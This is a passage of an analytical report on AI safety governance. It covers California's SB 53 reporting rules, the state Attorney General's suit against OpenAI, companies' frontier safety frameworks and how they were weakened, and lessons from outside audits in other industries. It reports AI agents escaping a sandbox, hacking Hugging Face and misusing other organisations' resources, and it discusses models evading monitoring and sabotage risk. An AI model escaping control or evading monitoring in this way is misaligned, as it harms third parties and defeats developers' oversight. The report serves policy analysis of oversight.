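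2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

Nobody reported any deaths or injuries from the intrusion, and the damage was apparently far below the level of a catastrophe, which rules out the first three categories. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident, and added that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

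The fourth category is less clear. It does not require any injury, and the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test measured the models' hacking ability, so the state could argue that the exception did not apply. The state would still have to show that the models had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, not just technical skill, and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably dispute both points.

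The developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company's staff investigate an incident and then determine whether the law requires a report. This self-classification can lead to null compliance, in which a developer that files nothing may have had no incidents or may have decided that its incidents did not meet the definition. The reports that developers do file are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2027.

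OpenAI announced its models' role in the intrusion on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. But KQED pointed out that nobody in government could know how often similar incidents had happened at companies that chose not to mention them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web.

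This gap comes from the law itself, not from a narrow interpretation by OpenAI. An earlier version of the bill had included some incidents that caused no harm, but lawmakers removed them to answer opponents' objections. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that the law was still strong and that he had worked hard to produce one the governor would sign. Industry groups had opposed the bill or demanded amendments, so companies had some influence on the definition before they had to apply it.

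### The Attorney General's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the intrusion in August 2026. The following month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

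The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the opening paragraphs, which set out the main accusations, do not mention SB 53. The Act could still be relevant because California's unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which allows the state to base a claim on the violation of another statute. SB 53 also expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

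The complaint makes several allegations that no court has tested:

- OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies and put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.
- It told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
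- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

The second allegation resembles a violation of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but in the complaint it supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The figure of 80 incidents, if correct, suggests that one company could have dozens of incidents that do not clearly meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The complaint's introduction does not describe how serious most of the 80 were.

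*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. SB 53's penalty section offers only fines of up to $1 million per violation, so the state could win much more under the older laws. Those laws are also broader, because a prosecutor can argue that a dangerous test was unfair or a public nuisance without showing that it met a technical definition. McBarnet argues that companies find broad principles harder to work around than precise definitions. That may apply here, but only if the court accepts this use of the older laws.

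OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the intrusion the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

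### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In August, before the suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web, relaying a Politico report, describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to request changes to the law. OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it, and it had strongly opposed a stricter bill that he vetoed in 2024.

OpenAI proposed that SB 53 cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

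This definition would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but it might not cover an agent that escaped and used another company's computers without accessing confidential data. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents misused other organizations' resources in the weeks before the attack, and some of that conduct could fall outside the proposed definition. A company that helps define a reportable incident can influence how many reports it later has to make.

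The request was still a concession, because the duty would have applied to OpenAI's own recent conduct. Calvin, who had criticized the company over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed it. Calvin wrote that policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release, so it helped to have OpenAI say so. Stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, which could make the company's own restrictions less of a disadvantage.

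OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and Politico said it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. They do not appear to have become law by early December. SB 53's annual review may not close the gap either, because the Department of Technology must reconsider which models and developers the Act covers, but not what counts as a critical safety incident.

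## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI companies

AI developers began publishing frontier safety frameworks before California or the EU required them. Many of these frameworks follow from pledges, made to governments in 2023 and 2024, that carried no penalties. A company interpreting its own framework has all the discretion described in the earlier sections, and it can also rewrite the framework.

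### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on capabilities and safety, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

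*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did. Each company also had to judge which of its models the pledges covered. The July text applied to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the company's own best one. If a company with the fifth-best model in the industry released a better one that still trailed the leaders, only the September text would cover it.

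At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model "at all" if it could not do so.

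Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Neither had one when the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already accepted that the commitments applied to them, so their failure to publish a framework is not null compliance.

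### How a framework works

Most frameworks combine a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard and someone inside the company who decides. Anthropic's rules on weapons, as they stood in 2025, show how the parts fit together:

1. **Threshold.** Anthropic described a level of capability at which a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
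2. **Test.** For its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated work on acquiring pathogens, and how accurately it answered biology questions.
3. **Safeguard.** A model past the threshold needed a set of protections called ASL-3. These included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model.
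4. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the protections were adequate.

Under the voluntary commitments, a company was supposed to stop if its safeguards were not ready. In December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

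A company can exercise discretion at every step. Stelling and colleagues collected many examples of the wording that allows this:

| Step | Example of wording | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Harm is "severe" or a risk is "acceptable" (several companies) | How much risk is too much |
| Test | G42 seeks outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate" | Whether outsiders check the result |
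| Safeguard | Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Whether new evidence changes the protections |
| Decision | OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks" | Whether to go ahead anyway |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Some vagueness in companies' voluntary commitments is reasonable because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks, but it also makes the commitments harder to enforce, as it does under SB 53.

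Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Meta's 2025 framework set its critical threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matched a rival's dangerous ability might not meet it. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

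Each company can apply such a rule honestly and the total risk can still grow. Suppose every company may add up to 10 percent to the risk that already exists, and five companies release models one after another:

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

The risk has risen by 61 percent, although no company added more than a small share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, raises the opposite concern that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful rivals. Both concerns are plausible, and no single company's framework can resolve them.

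### What companies could show for their White House pledges

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Apple had signed a year after the first group, so it had less time to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

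The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. (The study's results section gives 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.) Some of the eleven largely do not develop models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The highest average was 92 percent, for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but this figure is inflated because companies without models that generate audio or images received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

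A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that they found it had broken one. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have met the others without disclosing it. The scores also do not show that the pledges caused the conduct. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

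The scoring process shows how unclear the pledges were. Two researchers using the same rubric independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they initially agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main cause of the disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published. Companies can also disagree in good faith about what the pledges require.

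The researchers interpreted the vaguest wording in the companies' favor. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A stricter reading would have produced a lower score.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, all from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks on what companies had committed to do, regardless of whether they had done it. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

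The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring existing practices on every criterion would score 54 percent.

The gap was widest in governance, where a framework combining the best practices would score 75 percent but the median framework scored 20 percent. Companies could have copied the way banking and other industries use boards, auditors and risk officers, but eight of the twelve frameworks received no credit for an executive risk officer. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI had a median score of 6 percent, partly because researchers have not yet worked out what would be effective.

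The standard is deliberately demanding. SaferAI based it on its own earlier proposal and also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. Some of the best practices came from companies that do not build the most advanced models. These companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

Eight companies appear in both studies:

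| Company | Public evidence of keeping White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of written framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The percentages come from different scales, so the difference between a company's two scores is meaningless. But the rankings show that a company can publish a lot of evidence about its safety work and still promise little. Google ranks third in the table for evidence of conduct, but its framework scored about the same as those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Stelling and colleagues attribute the framework's score partly to discretionary phrasing.

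### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without the safety report, or model card, that usually accompanies a major model. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that critics said this violated both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Google could hardly argue that the model fell outside the White House pledges because it was behind the industry frontier, since the company had advertised it as its most capable model yet, leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

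Google considered the report not yet due because the model was what Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, called an "experimental" release. Doshi told TechCrunch on April 3 that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card after collecting feedback and launching the production version.

Postponing a report can be reasonable when a company is trying out a model on a limited group, because the company may change the model before the full launch and the report would soon be out of date. But days before Doshi's explanation, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to *Google DeepMind Gemini AI safety pledge*. The danger from a model depends on who can use it, whatever the company calls the release. If the label were enough to justify a delay, a company could postpone its report indefinitely.

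Google later published a six-page model card and promised a longer technical report with the final version. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". At least one AI governance expert called the card's information on safety testing "meager".

In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust in an open letter. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not excuse Google from its commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them, including the Seoul commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). PauseAI, a campaign group, treats the violation as established in its account of the dispute, *Google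 DeepMind's Broken Promises*. No one had the authority to decide the question, so both sides could keep their interpretations.

### Disputes over companies' own frameworks

A company should find it easier to interpret a framework that it wrote itself, but OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed that this is not always so. Anthropic had similar trouble in the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of instances in which it had not met the full letter of the policy:

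- It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced one of the tests named in the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to change the policy first.
- It had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- It had not designed one set of tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of the four shortfalls had created more than minimal risk. Its new version of the policy allowed six months between tests instead of three and resolved the ambiguity about replacing tests. The company explained that rushing tests would make them worse, which is plausible. All four shortfalls lowered its burden, but a company looking for shortfalls would not list times it did more than required.

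Anthropic also sometimes resolved doubts against its own interest. It has written that it applied the stricter safeguards to models that came close to certain thresholds without clearly passing them.

A harder case arose in February 2026. The policy required a written argument about the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the requirement for the argument and replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

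The timing is weak evidence of a self-serving motive, because the new threshold was part of a complete rewrite of the policy. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the policy did not require the full argument. Readers therefore got some of the analysis that the stricter interpretation would have given them.

xAI's conduct is more difficult to defend. Stelling and colleagues report that the company released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded cybersecurity thresholds that xAI had set out in a draft of its framework, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them. xAI may have concluded that the draft thresholds were poorly chosen, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

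### How the promises changed

Anthropic's policy is the best documented example of a promise changing over time, because the company publishes old versions and describes its revisions. These are the main changes that affected pausing and safeguards:

| Version | Date | Main provision or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
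| 2.0 | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The implied promise to pause disappeared, and some stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause if it thought this appropriate |

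PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recalls that the original policy said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. The exception for competitors' conduct was in a footnote from the start, though *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the first version was very narrow. The change in May 2025 was small, but Anthropic made it the same month it first put the ASL-3 protections into effect.

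Under its old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under Version 3.0, it promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, but will adopt some stronger ones only if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. For example, security good enough to stop theft by governments is now a recommendation to the industry.

In return, Anthropic promised to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models and to publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026). The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, and outsiders review the reports in certain circumstances.

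Other companies have made similar changes. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own:

- **OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to other companies' releases. It must acknowledge this publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, and its protections must remain stronger than its competitors'.
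- **Google DeepMind.** One of the index's reviewers judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, which it last updated in April 2026.
- **Meta.** The company's 2025 framework promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk. A reviewer found that Meta had retreated from its pause commitments, and the index lists a new framework from April 2026.

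The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, and some of these conclusions are the judgments of individual reviewers on its seven-expert panel. The institute also credits Google DeepMind with now covering manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, and Meta with adding loss of control to its list of risks.

Smaller edits can matter as much as the promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that one threshold had become less specific. The earlier version described AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, while the later version dropped the numerical example and referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell who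 would make the decision. xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that "we may notify" them.

Such edits may not change what the companies do. A company might simplify its public text while improving its internal procedures, or correct a number it found to be wrong. Unless the company explains an edit, outsiders can't tell whether it corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. Anthropic explained its rewrite at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

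### Whether a company can bind itself

Anthropic defends version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy by arguing that the original promises depended on knowledge and cooperation that did not develop. It had expected its thresholds to provide clear warnings. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

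Anthropic also argues that it might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

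Competition is the other part of the argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". If a careful company stops and a reckless one continues, the world may be no safer. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

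Critics reply that a promise is useful because it holds even when it becomes hard to keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

The dispute is partly about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He also accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees giving exactly this assurance more than a dozen times. If that recollection is accurate,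 the company benefited from a stronger reading of its policy than the text supported. A framework can therefore signal compliance even when its exceptions leave the company largely unconstrained.

A company that finds a promise expensive can keep it, interpret it narrowly or revise it. To cover revision, the first section's cost model needs another term, R, for what the company would lose by revising the promise, mainly the trust of customers, employees and governments. A company that cares only about cost will keep the promise as long as compliance costs less than R. Anthropic's record is consistent with this. It kept its promise on ASL-3 protections, which it says it could introduce "at reasonable costs", and withdrew more demanding promises before they fell due. But a sincere company that found the later safeguards unworkable would have done the same, so the record is not enough to determine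 Anthropic's motive.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for the company to admit this than to leave the promise in place and then use the exception for competitors. Using that exception would also have tempted Anthropic to describe its added risk as small even when it was not. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should press harder for regulation.

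By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three positions were conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies committed to stopping first, and their proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

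## What outside checks change

The leading AI developers would accept a pause only on terms that everyone can verify, but they still judge most of their own safety commitments. Companies in older industries have assessed themselves for decades. In a few cases, researchers could compare companies' promises and reports with what their plants released into the air and water.

### Responsible Care

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, created Responsible Care, a program it required all its members to adopt.

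*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether Responsible Care, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's program, worked. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no results that companies had to reach. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could have met it with a trivial reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check these assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

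Frontier safety frameworks also let each company set its own targets and judge whether it has met them. But American chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so King and Lenox could measure performance independently of the program. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

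Companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped them improve faster. In the simpler models, members improved more slowly than other companies. That difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study does not show that the program made its members worse. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which the association could have presented as a success for the program. But after 1990, only nonmembers began improving faster than before.

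The companies reported their own emissions, and members may have reported more carefully than others, which would make members look dirtier. The models also explained only a small part of the variation in companies' improvement. King and Lenox still thought that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry, whose own association inspected power plants. The association twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown.

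In 2002, a chemical industry representative responded to the research by saying that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security program with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful industry programs often use third parties to check compliance.

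### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Outsiders may not need to verify every promise companies make if a regulator is watching those companies. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

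Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties, perhaps because a company that volunteers under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

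The study was observational, and regulators may watch some kinds of facility more closely for reasons that also affect compliance. But if the finding holds for AI, the voluntary pledges made at the White House and in Seoul lacked an important condition for success, because no regulator was inspecting the companies that signed. The companies with the worst records, where self-policing would matter most, would also be the least reliable at it.

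### Vague law with an active regulator

American privacy law seems to contradict the idea that vague rules favor companies. Critics had good reason to call the law weak and incomplete, and much of the debate about it concerned notices and consent forms. But in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan looked beyond the text of the law. They interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data, and found a growing effort to avoid violating consumers' expectations.

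They credit several influences, including privacy advocates, the media, market pressure, the growth of a privacy profession and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had become an active privacy regulator. The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a company cannot be sure which practice it will challenge next.

In the first section's cost model, vague wording lowers q, the chance that a regulator rejects a narrow reading. The FTC example suggests that this effect depends on who decides what the wording means. If an active regulator can decide later that a practice was unfair, a cautious company may do more than the text clearly requires. McBarnet made the same argument about broad accounting principles.

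Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders, so the interviews are poor evidence about ordinary companies. The officers were also assessing their own work, and the engineers who built the products might have given a different account.

The interviews fit Short and Toffel's results fairly well, since both studies found that companies take their commitments more seriously when a regulator is active. The interviews also limit what one can conclude from Responsible Care, because routine verification may not be necessary for every company if a regulator's occasional cases worry the others. New York City's hiring law was also vaguely worded, but its enforcement agency mainly waited for complaints, so employers had little reason to be cautious.

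### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An outside check can fail if the company controls the checker. Starting in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

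Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their experiment included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this type of audit. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
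2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

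Near the end of the experiment, engineers also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors tended to report figures just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without attracting attention.

| Result | Old system | New system |
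|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, although auditors in the new system still reported too many figures just below the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the system rather than from a better group of auditors.

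Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest plants improved most, and they also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for large violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities such as electricity at about a tenth of the plants. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, with companies paying a fixed price for the audit.

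Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It also did not test how auditors interpret vague rules, since they compared a measurement with a numerical limit and never had to decide what an "acceptable" amount of dust was. The new system made the reports more honest, but it did not lead significantly more plants to submit an audit. In the second year, 30 percent of plants in the new system and 36 percent of the others submitted none. Some had closed or changed their products, but plants that did not submit an audit usually claimed that the requirement did not cover them.

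In terms of the cost model, the trial raised p, the chance that someone would discover a violation, under a rule so clear that q was close to 1. An audit of a vaguely worded AI safety rule might achieve less. Suppose an audit is certain, the chance that a court then rejects the company's reading is 20 percent, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, as it is for one violation of SB 53:

1 × 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000.

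A developer would still profit from a narrow reading that saves it more than $200,000. Audits would change this only if someone other than the company also decided what the rule means.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined a developer's reasoning in more depth than most outsiders have. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude models might sabotage their users' work. Anthropic gave the reviewers redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

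In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained how the reviews differed. It also promised to update its review if changes in the public version materially affected its opinions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

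Reviewers who see the full text can tell the public whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The next review was less reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on three kinds of catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. METR examined that section in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

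METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of how a model avoided monitoring could help others do the same. Even so, people who read only the public report would have gotten too favorable an impression of the monitoring.

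A completed form would have shown only that Anthropic had published a risk report and rated the risk. METR tested the argument for that rating and offered a different explanation, that risk is low because models cannot yet do enough damage. If so, risk may rise with the next model even if the company follows the same procedures.

METR had no power to change Anthropic's rating or delay a release. Its review covered only one of the report's three risks, and Anthropic had chosen to cooperate. A developer that expected an unfavorable result could decline, so outsiders may find it hardest to study the companies they most need to examine.

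### What the new laws reach

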